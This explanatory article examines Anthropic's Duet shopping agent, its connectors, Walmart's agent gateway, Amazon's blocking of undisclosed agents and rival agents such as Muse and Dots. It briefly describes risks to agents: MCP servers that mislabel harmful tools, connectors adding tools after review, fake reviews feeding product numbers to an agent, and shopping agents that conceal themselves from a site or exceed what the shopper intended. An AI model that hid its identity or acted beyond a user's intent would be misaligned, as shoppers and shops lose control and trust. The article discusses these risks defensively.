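Duet probably tries a connector before it opens its own browser. Particle News' *Anthropic lets Claude control your Mac to complete tasks* reports that, in an earlier feature, Claude controlled the screen only if no connector fitted the job. Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed that Duet follows the same rule.

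Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins for Duet. Plugins can consist mostly of saved instructions, so the total isn't a count of shops, or even of MCP servers. In July 2026, Anthropic counted just over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory. In September, it opened a portal for outside developers to submit plugins, which may explain part of the difference, but it hasn't published separate totals for connectors and plugins.

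The most popular connectors in Anthropic's *Claude Marketplace*, such as Google Drive and Canva, are for office work. Other connectors are for buying. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* includes one for booking Hertz rental cars, which a business owner who travels for work might use more often than a supermarket connector.

A directory listing could be valuable to a shop because Claude can suggest a listed connector when it is relevant to a conversation. A user who mentions an upcoming trip might see a suggestion to connect Hertz. Claude never suggests custom connectors, which users add themselves by entering a server's web address.

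Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory, but it doesn't review custom ones. After a connector is listed, the company behind it can add or change tools without submitting them to Anthropic, and Claude picks up the new tools the next time it connects. A shop whose connector offered only product searches when Anthropic reviewed it could later add a tool for placing orders, though Duet would still need the user's approval to pay.

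A tool's description isn't a reliable safeguard either, because a server can label a harmful tool as harmless. MCP's rules therefore require applications to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When adding a shop to Duet by hand, it's safer to get the address from the shop's official site than from an email or a search advert.

It is unclear which of the newer commerce standards Duet supports. Shopify's instructions for using Shop Pay with agents rely on UCP, so Duet may use UCP when it pays with Shop Pay. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* also mentions UCP, but for agents that shops build to serve their own customers. Anthropic hasn't said whether Duet can sign AP2 mandates or whether its browser recognises WebMCP tools. If it does, Duet could buy more reliably from shops without a connector.

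## Can Duet shop at Walmart, and which shops let agents in?

Duet probably can't use Walmart's gateway for agents yet. Neither Walmart nor Anthropic appears to have announced access for Duet, or for Claude in any other form. Walmart admits agents by invitation, and the outside assistants it has named as partners are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

Other shops have their own rules, so the answer changes from one to the next:

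| Shop | Policy on outside agents | What it means for Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart and Sam's Club | Invitation-only gateway, plus terms for agents | No announced access to the gateway; could try the ordinary website |
| Home Depot | Will admit agents that identify themselves and their customer | Depends on whether Duet can do both |
| Eligible Shopify merchants | Browser agents can check out | Should be able to buy, with the user's approval |
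| Amazon | Blocks agents it hasn't authorised | Almost certainly barred |

### Is Claude on Walmart's list?

Walmart doesn't appear to have published a full list of approved agents. The closest it has come is a sentence about where it already sells, in its launch post, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sentence mentions Walmart's own shopping assistant, Sparky, and integrations with "Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others".

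That sentence describes existing partnerships, not approvals for the gateway. But on the day of the launch, Reuters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as examples of assistants that can connect through the gateway. Neither statement mentions Claude.

"And others" could include Claude, but it would be odd for neither company to mention it, since both made announcements about agents on 21 October and access to Walmart would have been a selling point for Duet.

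Duet and the gateway both use MCP, but Walmart decides which applications can connect. Rijo reports that Walmart invites companies that build agents to request access and describes the beta as an early, invitation-only programme.

Anthropic would therefore have to apply for access, because a Duet user can't get it alone. A user who found the gateway's address could try adding it to Claude as a custom connector, but Walmart could refuse the connection. If Anthropic gets access, the clearest sign will probably be a Walmart connector in Claude's directory.

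### Can Duet use Walmart's website instead?

Duet might be able to shop at Walmart the way a person does, by signing in to the customer's account in its browser. Walmart acknowledges that agents may already shop on its site this way, and complains that they can get stuck. The coverage of its announcement mentions no general ban on browser agents, but Walmart has written terms for agents and says it will block any that break them.

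Walmart's terms could stop Duet from paying in its usual way. They forbid agents to change a customer's payment method, according to *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026). Duet normally pays with a credential from the user's wallet, such as a one-time card number from Link. If the Walmart account already has a saved card, entering a different number at checkout might count as changing the payment method.

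Duet could avoid this by using the saved card, but it's unclear whether Anthropic allows that. The simplest solution is for Duet to fill the cart and the user to pay in the Walmart app, after seeing the delivery date and the full total.

Orders that an agent places this way look the same in the order history as the customer's own, so a household can't tell which items a person chose and which an agent did. Walmart gives this as one of its reasons for creating Agent Profiles.

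### What the gateway lets an agent do and see

An approved agent can use the gateway to search for products and place orders at Walmart and at Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of membership warehouses. The beta is for companies and developers. Customers won't need Walmart+, the company's paid membership, to use the new tools.

Walmart has described what an agent can reach:

| Information or action | Agent's access |
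|---|---|
| Prices, offers and fees | The same prices as human shoppers, with offers and fees shown before purchase |
| The customer's usual items | Walmart helps the agent find them |
| The wider shopping history | None |
| Payment card details | None |
| The choice of payment method | Cannot change it |
| Other personal information | Only what the task requires |

In Walmart's own example, an agent can find a customer's usual sourdough bread without seeing their other purchases.

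This protects past purchases better than future ones. An agent that does the weekly shop will have data on what it bought, and after a few months that could give it a fairly complete picture of the household. Duet can also read a connected mailbox, which may still contain old Walmart order confirmations, so the gateway alone may not keep a user's shopping history private.

The promise of equal prices matters because an agent may know things about its user that a shop could use to charge more. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend no more than $100 on a coffee maker. If the agent tells the shop about that limit, the shop could raise its price from $80 to $95. Walmart rules this out, saying "We price products, not people", as EconoTimes reports. The promise doesn't cover the order in which the gateway lists products, which can also influence an agent's choice.

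### Can Walmart enforce its terms?

Under Walmart's terms, agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends". This rule is sensible, but it will be hard for Walmart to check because Walmart sees the agent's requests, not the conversation in which the customer explained what they wanted. If a customer asks for ten packs of paper and the agent orders ten boxes, the order may look normal to Walmart.

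The rules on payment are easier to enforce than the rule on intentions. Walmart can withhold card details and give agents no tool for changing the payment method, so even an agent that ignored the rules couldn't do much. To enforce the rule on intentions, Walmart probably has to rely on complaints, returns and unusual patterns of orders. It could then block the agent, but only after some customers had received the wrong goods.

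Customers can use Walmart's returns process when an agent doesn't act as they intended. That is more reassuring than Shopify's terms for personal agents, under which the user is responsible, but it may not mean a refund for every mistake. It's unclear from the coverage what happens with spoiled food, or who pays if an item can't be returned.

### How Agent Profiles work

The first time an agent shops through the gateway, Walmart automatically creates an Agent Profile, the agent's own entry in the customer's account. The customer then links the profile by signing in to Walmart, so they shouldn't need to give the agent a password.

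Each profile has its own list of purchases. Someone who uses Muse for groceries and ChatGPT for presents could see which one ordered a duplicate birthday gift and switch off only that agent. Customers can also delete a profile.

By default, the customer has to approve every purchase. They can instead let the agent buy without approval up to a spending limit (Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200). Walmart says it may still ask the customer to confirm an order within the limit. It hasn't said when, but an unusually large order or a new delivery address would be obvious reasons.

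Walmart promised the profiles within a month of its announcement, so by about 21 November. On 29 October, PYMNTS still described them as due in November. No news report of a launch seems to have appeared by early December. Walmart may have started with a small group of customers, or it may be late.

### What would a $100 limit cover?

Walmart hasn't specified whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month, as Rijo points out. The difference could be large. Take an invented office that sets a $100 limit and has an agent place three orders in a week:

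| Order | Price | If the limit is per order | If the limit is a weekly or monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper | $34 | Goes through | Goes through, leaving $66 |
| Cleaning supplies | $46 | Goes through | Goes through, leaving $20 |
| Coffee | $41 | Goes through | $21 over the limit, so the agent can't buy it unattended |

With a limit per order, the agent spends $121 without reaching it. If the limit applies to the total, the agent spends $80 and then presumably has to ask about the coffee. A daily limit would give the same result as a limit per order, as long as the three orders are on different days.

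An agent that placed one $90 order a week would spend $4,680 a year without breaking a $100 limit per order, while a $100 monthly limit would cap its spending at $1,200 a year. An agent could also easily get around a per-order limit, even by accident, by splitting a $180 order into two $90 orders, perhaps because the items ship separately.

There are some hints that Walmart's limit covers total spending rather than each order. In its press release, Walmart compares a profile to "adding someone as a cardholder on your credit card", and a cardholder's limit normally covers everything they have charged, not just the latest purchase. PYMNTS also writes of a cap on the agent's spending. But neither source defines the limit, so until Walmart publishes the rule, it's safer to keep approval switched on or to choose a limit that would be tolerable if the agent spent it on every order.

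### Would Duet be able to buy unattended?

If Duet joined the gateway, Anthropic's payment rule would still require it to ask the user before every purchase. With a Walmart limit of $100, Walmart would not ask the user to approve a $34 order of paper, but Duet still would.

An order goes through only if both companies' systems allow it, so the stricter rule applies. A user who kept Walmart's default might therefore have to approve the same order twice, once for Duet and once for Walmart. That would be tedious, but Walmart's request would come directly from the shop, so it could reveal a mistake in Duet's description of the order.

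Payment would also work differently from Duet's usual method. Walmart keeps the card details, so the charge would presumably go to the card in the customer's Walmart account, with no need for Link or Shop Pay. Anthropic's approval rule should still apply, because this would still be a payment.

This makes Duet a poor match for the kind of agent shopping Walmart has in mind. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, has singled out recurring purchases such as groceries, according to Digital Commerce 360. He calls agents "a more sophisticated version" of the subscriptions and repeat orders Walmart already offers. A subscription saves effort because the customer doesn't have to approve each delivery. Duet could detect that the office is low on coffee and prepare the order, but someone would still have to approve it every time.

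### What Walmart learned from selling inside ChatGPT

Walmart had already tried a different arrangement. In October 2025, it announced a partnership with OpenAI that would let people buy its goods inside ChatGPT (Walmart, 2025). The Decoder's *"Agentic commerce" is Walmart's new way* describes how customers would search in a conversation and buy immediately through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, without search results or a shopping cart.

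That checkout wasn't flexible enough to last in its original form, and Walmart's app in ChatGPT now sends shoppers to Walmart's own checkout.

The change suggests that finding a product in a chat and paying for it there are separate problems. A quick checkout works better for someone buying one lamp than for a supermarket customer with 30 items. The first version's limits could have put people off, so the change doesn't show that they don't want to buy through AI.

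Walmart made a similar deal with Google. PYMNTS's *Walmart Teams With Google to Promote 'Agent-Led Commerce'* reports that the companies announced it on 11 January 2026 and built it around Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for checkouts by agents. The deal covers goods from both Walmart and Sam's Club.

Through the gateway, an outside agent can choose the goods, but Walmart still keeps the customer's account, the payment and the record of the order. If more people start their shopping in an AI app, Walmart can sell to them there and keep most of its relationship with them.

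Walmart expects shoppers to move from typing searches and clicking on results to using systems that understand what they want and act on it. Analysts at EMARKETER think early movers like Walmart will have an outsize advantage, even if people adopt agents slowly. They cite a YouGov poll in which 42% of US adults said they were at least somewhat likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best possible price, which no current agent can do.

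### Why Amazon keeps agents out

Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site in September 2026. According to Sunil, Amazon said it had unsuccessfully asked Meta to leave its shop out of the service. Amazon also complained that Meta had no permission to send Muse to the site and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing.

Amazon had made similar complaints about Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers wrote to Perplexity, accusing it of using the agent covertly in Amazon's store and demanding that it stop and identify its agents. Amazon sued in November, alleging that Perplexity had tried to conceal the agents so they could keep using the site.

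In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from accessing Amazon's website through Comet. Judges usually grant such an order only if the side requesting it seems likely to win, so this was a success for Amazon. But it wasn't a final judgment, and the situation may have changed since March. The order applied to Perplexity, so it doesn't directly bind Anthropic.

The underlying dispute is whether an agent needs only the customer's permission to shop on Amazon or Amazon's as well. A customer can lawfully visit the site and could ask a friend to order something for them, so it may seem natural that they can ask an agent. Amazon, however, owns the site and sets conditions for using it. An agent that doesn't identify itself is also harder for Amazon to distinguish from a program that copies prices or tests stolen passwords.

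Amazon has commercial reasons too. EMARKETER considers it understandably reluctant to hurt its advertising business. Sellers pay Amazon to show their products to shoppers, and those adverts are worth less if software reads the page. But Walmart also sells adverts, so advertising can't be the whole explanation. Amazon is the largest online retailer in the United States and may have less need for the customers that other companies' agents would bring.

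Amazon objects to other companies' AI agents buying from its shop, but it promotes its own AI shopping tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. Much like the agents Amazon objects to, Buy for Me can buy products from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app.

### Do Amazon's rules bar Duet?

Amazon's rules almost certainly bar Duet too, unless Amazon has given Anthropic permission, which neither company appears to have announced. When Amazon blocked Muse, it told users that unauthorised AI agents violate its conditions of use, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times. That wording covers other companies' agents as well. Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI, so it isn't only pursuing companies it has quarrelled with in public.

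Amazon might find Duet easier to detect and block than Comet, even if Duet doesn't announce itself. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, so its visits can look much like the customer's. Duet's browser runs in a data centre, and websites can often recognise data-centre traffic by its internet address.

It isn't worth trying to get around a block. Customers also accept Amazon's conditions, so an unauthorised agent could cause trouble for the account holder as well as for Anthropic. Duet can still help without entering the shop. It could keep a list of what the office needs and check old receipts to see which paper the office bought last time. The user could then place the order on Amazon in a minute or two.

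### Home Depot and the shops in between

Angie Brown, chief information officer of the American home-improvement chain Home Depot, said the company will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, PYMNTS reports. Home Depot is discussing with Meta how Muse should do that.

This deals with Amazon's complaint about hidden agents without shutting all of them out. It could also help a shop resolve mistakes, because the shop would know from the start that an agent placed the order and for whom. Identifying Duet as an agent may be simple, since Anthropic could have its browser announce itself to each site. Confirming the customer is harder, because a shop needs some reason to believe that the named customer sent the agent. A sign-in to the customer's account would help, but a shop that also sells to people without accounts would need another method.

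Shopify's eligible merchants are currently the easiest shops for Duet to buy from because they already accept browser agents. A small business that wants to try Duet's purchasing would do better to start with one of them than with Walmart.

Fees could still change how willing shops are to let agents in. In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. On a $34 order of paper, a hypothetical 5% commission would cost the shop $1.70. A shop with thin margins might prefer agents that charge less, or customers who come to its own site.

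Many merchants that want agents' business aren't ready for it either. Another PYMNTS report found that only 15% had product data that agents could readily use. If a listing shows the paper's size only in a photograph, an agent may order the wrong size or skip the product.

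## Where does Duet leave Anthropic among companies building agents that buy?

Anthropic is stronger with retailers than with shoppers. Companies such as Shopify and Priceline run shopping agents on its Claude models, and many agents and shops use MCP, the standard it created. But Anthropic has so far offered Duet only through a US waitlist, while Meta's Muse has millions of users and OpenAI sells Dots to subscribers around the world.

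### Who does what when an agent buys

A purchase by an agent usually involves an agent that acts for the customer, software that the retailer uses to sell, a wallet that pays, and a protocol that connects them. The largest AI companies are each trying to supply more than one of these:

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent for the customer | Duet | Dots | Muse |
| Software for retailers | Claude models and a free blueprint for agents | Blueprint made with NVIDIA | Wants Muse to deal with businesses' own agents |
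| Wallet | None; Duet uses Link or Shop Pay | ChatGPT Wallet | Works with Stripe |
| Protocol | MCP, which it gave to a foundation | Agentic Commerce Protocol, with Stripe | Personal Agent Protocol, in development |

Google is strongest in the last row, with its Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and Agent Payments Protocol.

Duet doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of buying agent. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* separates chat platforms with built-in shopping, browsers that can shop, and personal agents that run on the customer's own device. It lists Claude Cowork, which Duet grew out of, as a personal agent. Duet is a personal agent too, but it runs in Anthropic's data centre and visits shops in its own browser.

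### The blueprint for retailers

On 2 September 2026, seven weeks before it announced Duet, Anthropic published a blueprint called Claude for commerce. It is free, working code for companies to build their own agents on Claude, with examples for retail, travel, telecoms and entertainment. A retailer copies the code, connects it to its own catalogue and maintains the result. Anthropic doesn't support the code or guarantee that it works.

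One of the blueprint's two agents is a shopping agent that runs inside the retailer's app and talks to customers. In a demonstration on Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* page, a shopper asks for a home office setup for under $800. The agent searches the catalogue, compares the options and fills the cart. It also remembers that the shopper has a small apartment with no storage, which could help with the next order. After a purchase, it can answer questions about delivery and returns.

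The merchant agent works for the people who run the shop. It can explain why sales fell, warn that an item is running out, correct a listing, draft a marketing campaign, or propose a discount and show how it would affect the profit margin.

The merchant agent can't make any of these changes on its own. It shows each proposed change on a card, and a staff member has to approve it outside the conversation, for instance by pressing a button. *Commerce agent*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states that "an approval typed in chat approves nothing." The software also checks the change against the retailer's limits, such as the largest price move allowed, when the agent proposes it and again just before it takes effect.

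#### Invented prices

A shopping agent that makes up a price can mislead the customer and cost the retailer money. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) explains how the blueprint guards against this. The retailer's server records every product number it gives the agent during a session and keeps any other number out of the cart, including one the agent invents or picks up from a fake review. To show a product, the agent sends its number and the server fills in the name and price.

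This protects the product cards better than it protects the agent's own sentences. Claude is instructed to state only prices it has received, but a model can fail to follow an instruction. Shazal and Koen therefore advise retailers to test whether every price in an answer comes from the shop's data.

The server also enforces quantity limits, because agents repeat requests in ways that people rarely do. Suppose a venue sells each customer at most four tickets and the cart already holds three. Without this check, an agent that requests one more ticket and repeats the request because the first reply was slow would end up with five. The server checks what the cart would contain after each request, so it rejects the second one.

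#### Pushy selling

Bacudo (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude commerce blueprint for retailers* that the blueprint also includes controls meant to avoid manipulative upselling. Upselling means persuading customers to buy more than they planned, or something more expensive.

Sales pressure is harder to control than prices. Software can check a price against a catalogue, but it takes judgement to decide whether "you may also want the extended warranty" is useful advice or pressure. Retailers also own whatever they build from the code, so a retailer that wanted a pushier agent could try rewriting its instructions.

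Anthropic promises retailers "bigger baskets" in its sales pitch. It reports that at retailers running shopping agents on Claude, carts have grown by up to 35% and customers are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. A larger cart doesn't prove that anyone felt pressured, since an agent that suggests batteries for a toy can make the cart larger and the customer happier. But a retailer that judges its agent by cart size has a reason to tolerate some pushiness.

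The figures are weak evidence that the agents work this well. PYMNTS points out that they come from Anthropic, not an independent test. "Up to" also describes the best case, and customers who ask a shop's agent for help may already be closer to buying than those who don't.

### Partners and the decision to leave out checkout

Anthropic launched the blueprint with four main partners. Shopify planned a public version of the code that its merchants can connect to their catalogues, Digital Commerce 360 reports. Visa and Mastercard will use the designs with merchants in their networks, and the consulting firm Accenture will use them with its clients. Bacudo lists other companies that build on Claude, including Intuit, Wix, Square and Zomato. Priceline runs the latest version of its travel assistant, Penny, on Claude.

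Visa and Mastercard could help Anthropic reach merchants that would never look for an AI developer themselves. Both companies also have a reason to take part, because shoppers keep paying by card when checkout stays with the retailer.

The shopping agent can't charge a customer. It can show the cart with a button to place the order, but the customer has to press it, and the retailer or its payment provider takes the money. If the retailer uses a checkout page run by another company, the app opens that page without passing its address through the model, so a hijacked agent couldn't swap in a fake payment page that way.

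Anthropic explains the decision by calling Claude "your intelligence layer, not a storefront or checkout", and says it has no interest in owning catalogues, supply chains or deliveries. The decision also means that Anthropic avoids much of the work of handling refunds and fraud, and that retailers don't have to hand their customers to a possible competitor.

Leaving payment to the retailer doesn't set Anthropic apart, though. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a retail blueprint, built with OpenAI, and also promises that retailers keep control of prices and payments. The blueprint supports Google's UCP too, so a retailer can build once and sell through several companies' agents.

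Digital Commerce 360 reads the blueprint as a clear attempt to compete with OpenAI and Google in agent commerce. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches two commerce agents while insisting it isn’t moving into commerce* (2026) instead describes Anthropic as a supplier of tools to existing shops, in contrast to OpenAI's more public push to sell to consumers. Shopifreaks' reading was more accurate in September, but Duet has since weakened it because Anthropic now also has an agent that can choose where a customer shops.

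### When Claude works for both the buyer and the shop

Suppose Duet is looking for an office chair under $300 and asks a furniture shop's assistant for advice. If the shop built its assistant from Anthropic's blueprint, Claude is on both sides of the sale. Duet should find the best chair for the money, while the shop would rather sell the $290 model than the $180 one.

A buyer and a seller can safely use the same spreadsheet program because it doesn't recommend anything. An AI model does, so it matters more whose interests it serves. Each agent gets its instructions from a different party, which should keep the two roles apart. But both agents come from one company and may have the same blind spots, as the AI manager and shopkeeper did in Project Vend. If the shop's assistant gives a bad reason to buy the expensive chair, Duet might find it convincing too, because of a blind spot they share.

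The two agents may not be equally capable, either. Shazal and Koen suggest that retailers start with a Sonnet model for agents that talk to customers, where speed matters, and with the more capable Opus for merchant agents. Duet runs on Opus 5.5, so it would often deal with a smaller model. Buyers with the stronger model had a small advantage in Project Deal, but this matters little at shops with fixed prices.

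Anthropic has partly addressed the conflict. *Claude is a space to think*, its policy statement from February 2026, promises that users, not advertisers, will initiate Claude's dealings with other businesses, and that Claude will work for the user. That covers Duet's side of the sale. The commerce page rules out advertising and paid placement of Claude in the agents that retailers build. Neither covers a Claude agent buying from another Claude agent.

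Shazal and Koen come closest, because they expect that some of a shop's visitors will eventually be agents buying for their users. They argue that the blueprint's checks on product numbers and approvals will make it safe to let those agents in. This addresses retailers' worry about unfamiliar agents, but buyers may still worry that an agent has divided loyalties.

Retailers may have a complaint of their own. Anthropic tells them that a shopping agent in their own app lets customers buy "without going to a marketplace or third-party assistant". Duet is a third-party assistant, so a furniture shop could pay Anthropic to help keep its customers and then find Duet recommending a different shop to some of them.

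There is no evidence that Duet favours shops that use Claude. Anthropic would gain a little if it did, because those shops pay to use Claude when they answer Duet's questions. Anthropic could settle the matter by promising that Duet compares offers without considering which AI model a shop uses.

### How Anthropic makes money from this

Anthropic says its income comes from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. In agent commerce, it therefore earns money from both retailers and shoppers without taking part in the sale. Retailers get the blueprint for free but pay for Claude each time a customer talks to their agent, and Duet's users pay for a Pro or Max subscription.

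Business customers probably matter more to Anthropic than Duet does for now. According to Shao, Anthropic said in April 2026 that more than 1,000 of them were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months earlier. Anthropic would need more than 4,000 Pro subscribers at $20 a month to earn as much as it does from one of those customers.

#### Advertising

Anthropic doesn't sell advertising in Claude. Its February policy rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements the user didn't ask for. Anthropic explains the policy with the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts would look for the likely cause, such as stress or noise, while one that depends on adverts would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The user couldn't easily tell which motive produced the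 advice.

In the same policy, Anthropic says it wants to support shopping and is particularly interested in having Claude handle a purchase or booking from start to finish when a user asks for one. Duet, released eight months later, is a step towards that.

The promise isn't permanent, but Anthropic says it will explain its reasons openly if it ever needs to change its approach. It also warns that advertising tends to spread through a product once a company starts to depend on the income, which is a good argument for holding Anthropic to its original policy.

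Duet is advert-free, but when it searches a shop's website, the shop may still put sponsored products at the top of the page. Anthropic's policy doesn't remove them.

#### Commission

Anthropic doesn't appear to take a commission on what Duet buys, and none of its announcements mentions one. The February policy covers advertising but not commissions, so Anthropic could start charging merchants a fee without violating the policy's wording.

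A commission would create some of the problems the policy warns about. With a hypothetical 5% fee, an agent's maker would earn $9 from the $180 chair, $14.50 from the $290 one, and nothing if the agent advised the user to keep the old chair. Fees that vary between shops would be worse, because the maker would then care where the user bought the chair as well as how much it cost.

Subscriptions also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic earns the same $20 whether Duet compares two shops or ten, but the longer search costs more to run. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep searches short, and a buyer might pay slightly more for a chair as a result. This conflict is milder than the one created by commission, because the user can ask for a longer search and Anthropic gains nothing from a higher price.

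### How Duet compares with Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. All three agents can work in the background and buy things, but the companies behind them differ in whom they charge and how they handle payment. The table shows the position in early December:

| | Claude Duet | Meta's Muse | OpenAI's Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Professionals and small-business owners | Consumers | People at work at first, now also at home |
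| Availability | US waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers | United States and Canada | Worldwide on paid plans; ChatGPT Wallet began with US Pro subscribers |
| Price | No extra fee; plans from $20 a month | Free; extra use and better models cost money | Plans from $20 a month |
| Payment | Link or Shop Pay | Stripe | ChatGPT Wallet |
| Approval | User approves every payment | General rule unclear; Walmart asks by default | User approves every Wallet purchase with a security check |
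| Income from purchases | None announced | Plans to charge merchants a fee | None for now |

Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok Bot, are also competitors. The table leaves them out because it isn't clear enough how their agents pay, when they ask for approval or what they cost.

#### Muse: free for shoppers, with a fee for shops

Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people have set up Muse and about a quarter of them use it on a given day. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that shopping is the most common use and that the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, people bought so much that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits.

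These are the strongest public signs that people will let an agent buy for them. But they come from a company that wants investors to believe in the product, and they don't include how many of the 10 million have bought anything. The average can also be misleading, because a few expensive flights would raise it a lot.

Meta plans to make money by charging a business when Muse helps it complete a sale. Zuckerberg said Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and he expects Muse to bring in even more. That is ambitious because, at a hypothetical fee of 5%, a user would have to spend $6,000 a year through Muse, or make 30 purchases of $200, for Meta to earn $300.

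Meta also promised at launch to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). This makes its position closer to Anthropic's than you might expect from a company that depends on advertising. The main difference is the fee, which gives Meta a direct interest in whether its users buy.

Meta needs the income because Muse is expensive to run. It spent almost $35 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in the third quarter, mostly for AI, and paid out more cash than it took in. Meta could offer less for free if the fees bring in less than it expects. Duet's users already pay towards its running costs through their subscriptions.

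#### Dots: a closer rival

Dots competes with Duet more directly because OpenAI also designed it for work. At first, only paying ChatGPT users could use it. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried it on office tasks much like those Anthropic advertises for Duet. His agent declined an invitation that clashed with his calendar, answered his bookkeeper's questions and found the lease he needed for an insurance form, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). After limited testing, Newton was more impressed with Dots than with the other agents he had tried. He hadn't tried Duet because Anthropic had not yet released it.

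OpenAI has since offered Dots to more people and for more purposes. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI added Dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that Dots is now available in Europe and is on by default for Enterprise customers. Its examples include many household tasks. In one, Dots notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches prices and prepares a refund request for approval.

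That example would also suit Duet, since it depends on reading old receipts rather than choosing a product. Anthropic advertises Duet with examples about permits and investor decks instead.

#### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for purchases, on 13 November 2026. It developed the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user saves a card once, then sees the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card details.

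The method resembles how Duet pays through Link, but it has some advantages. The face or fingerprint check stops someone who picks up an unlocked phone from approving an order. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved, which could help in a dispute. It also promises that customers keep their card's rewards and its protection against problems such as defective goods. The published information on Link and Duet is vaguer about who pays for mistakes. People may still get used to scanning a finger without reading the order.

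The companies may also come to differ on approval. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually set limits on spending, types of goods or time periods and let the agent buy within them. Duet's fixed approval rule is safer for now, but it could become a disadvantage for routine orders if other agents prove reliable without one.

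OpenAI wasn't taking a cut of purchases at launch, but the coverage said "for now," so it could start later. A company with its own wallet could add a fee more easily than Anthropic, which would need an agreement with Stripe or Shopify, or with each merchant separately.

Owning a wallet doesn't let an agent buy from every shop. Amazon blocks Dots, as it does other agents, and United Airlines said two days before the Wallet's launch that it would stop agents from booking tickets. OpenAI also warns that some websites may block its agents by accident and that fraud filters may reject legitimate orders. It has published advice for merchants and is working with four fraud-prevention companies to reduce these errors. Duet probably runs into the same problems, and Anthropic depends partly on Stripe and Shopify to solve them.

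### Does MCP help Anthropic sell Duet?

MCP makes Duet more useful, but it does the same for Duet's rivals, so Anthropic's commercial advantage from creating MCP is easy to overestimate.

Duet's reach is the first point in Anthropic's favour. Its long list of connectors exists largely because other companies build and maintain MCP servers, more than Anthropic could have managed alone. Anthropic's employees also have the final say over MCP's technical direction, so they know early what is coming and can push for features that an agent like Duet needs. Many developers discovered Claude through MCP, and some of them now choose AI models for their employers.

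The main counterargument is that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot can use the same MCP servers as Duet, so each shop that opens one is potentially available to them too. Walmart's gateway is the clearest example. It runs on the standard Anthropic created, but the outside assistants Walmart has named all come from Anthropic's competitors.

Buying agents now differ mostly in things outside MCP: whether shops permit them, how well they handle payment and how many customers they have. Other companies lead the standards for checkout and payment. Meta is also developing the Personal Agent Protocol with Shopify, Walmart and other partners to define how a customer's agent deals with a business's agent. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects agents to stop navigating websites the way people do. That would favour structured connections like MCP's, but Meta's protocol could take over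 some of what MCP does. It isn't clear whether the two would work together.

A better argument for MCP's value to Anthropic is that the company would be worse off without it. A shop that could afford to build a link to only one AI product would probably choose ChatGPT, with its 1.2 billion weekly users, and Duet would come far down the list. With a common standard, the shop can build one server for ChatGPT and later admit Duet at little extra cost. An open standard is most useful to companies that couldn't persuade every shop to build something just for them, and in the consumer market Anthropic is one of them.

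On balance, MCP keeps Duet from falling behind other agents on connections but doesn't put it ahead. Anthropic still has to persuade users that Duet uses those connections better.

### A small preview against larger rivals

OpenAI has a much larger reach than Anthropic. It reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users on 13 November 2026, and nearly 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Neither figure counts users of Dots, which only some paying subscribers could use until December. Anthropic hasn't published a number for Duet.

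Reach matters because it tends to grow by itself. Shops give priority to agents that bring many customers, and customers prefer agents that more shops accept. Companies also learn from each purchase where their agents fail. If Muse handled one purchase for each person who set it up, Meta would have 10 million examples to learn from, while Anthropic has only the purchases its invited subscribers make between other tasks. Customers' habits are another problem for Anthropic, and Shao suggests it may have launched Duet partly to give its subscribers an assistant before they settled on a rival's.

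Still, a small preview suits a product that spends other people's money, because a fault that makes an agent order twice would affect a few customers instead of millions. OpenAI also limited ChatGPT Wallet at first, to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan. So in November, an invited Claude subscriber on a $20 plan could let an agent pay, while a ChatGPT Plus subscriber paying the same price could not yet use the Wallet.

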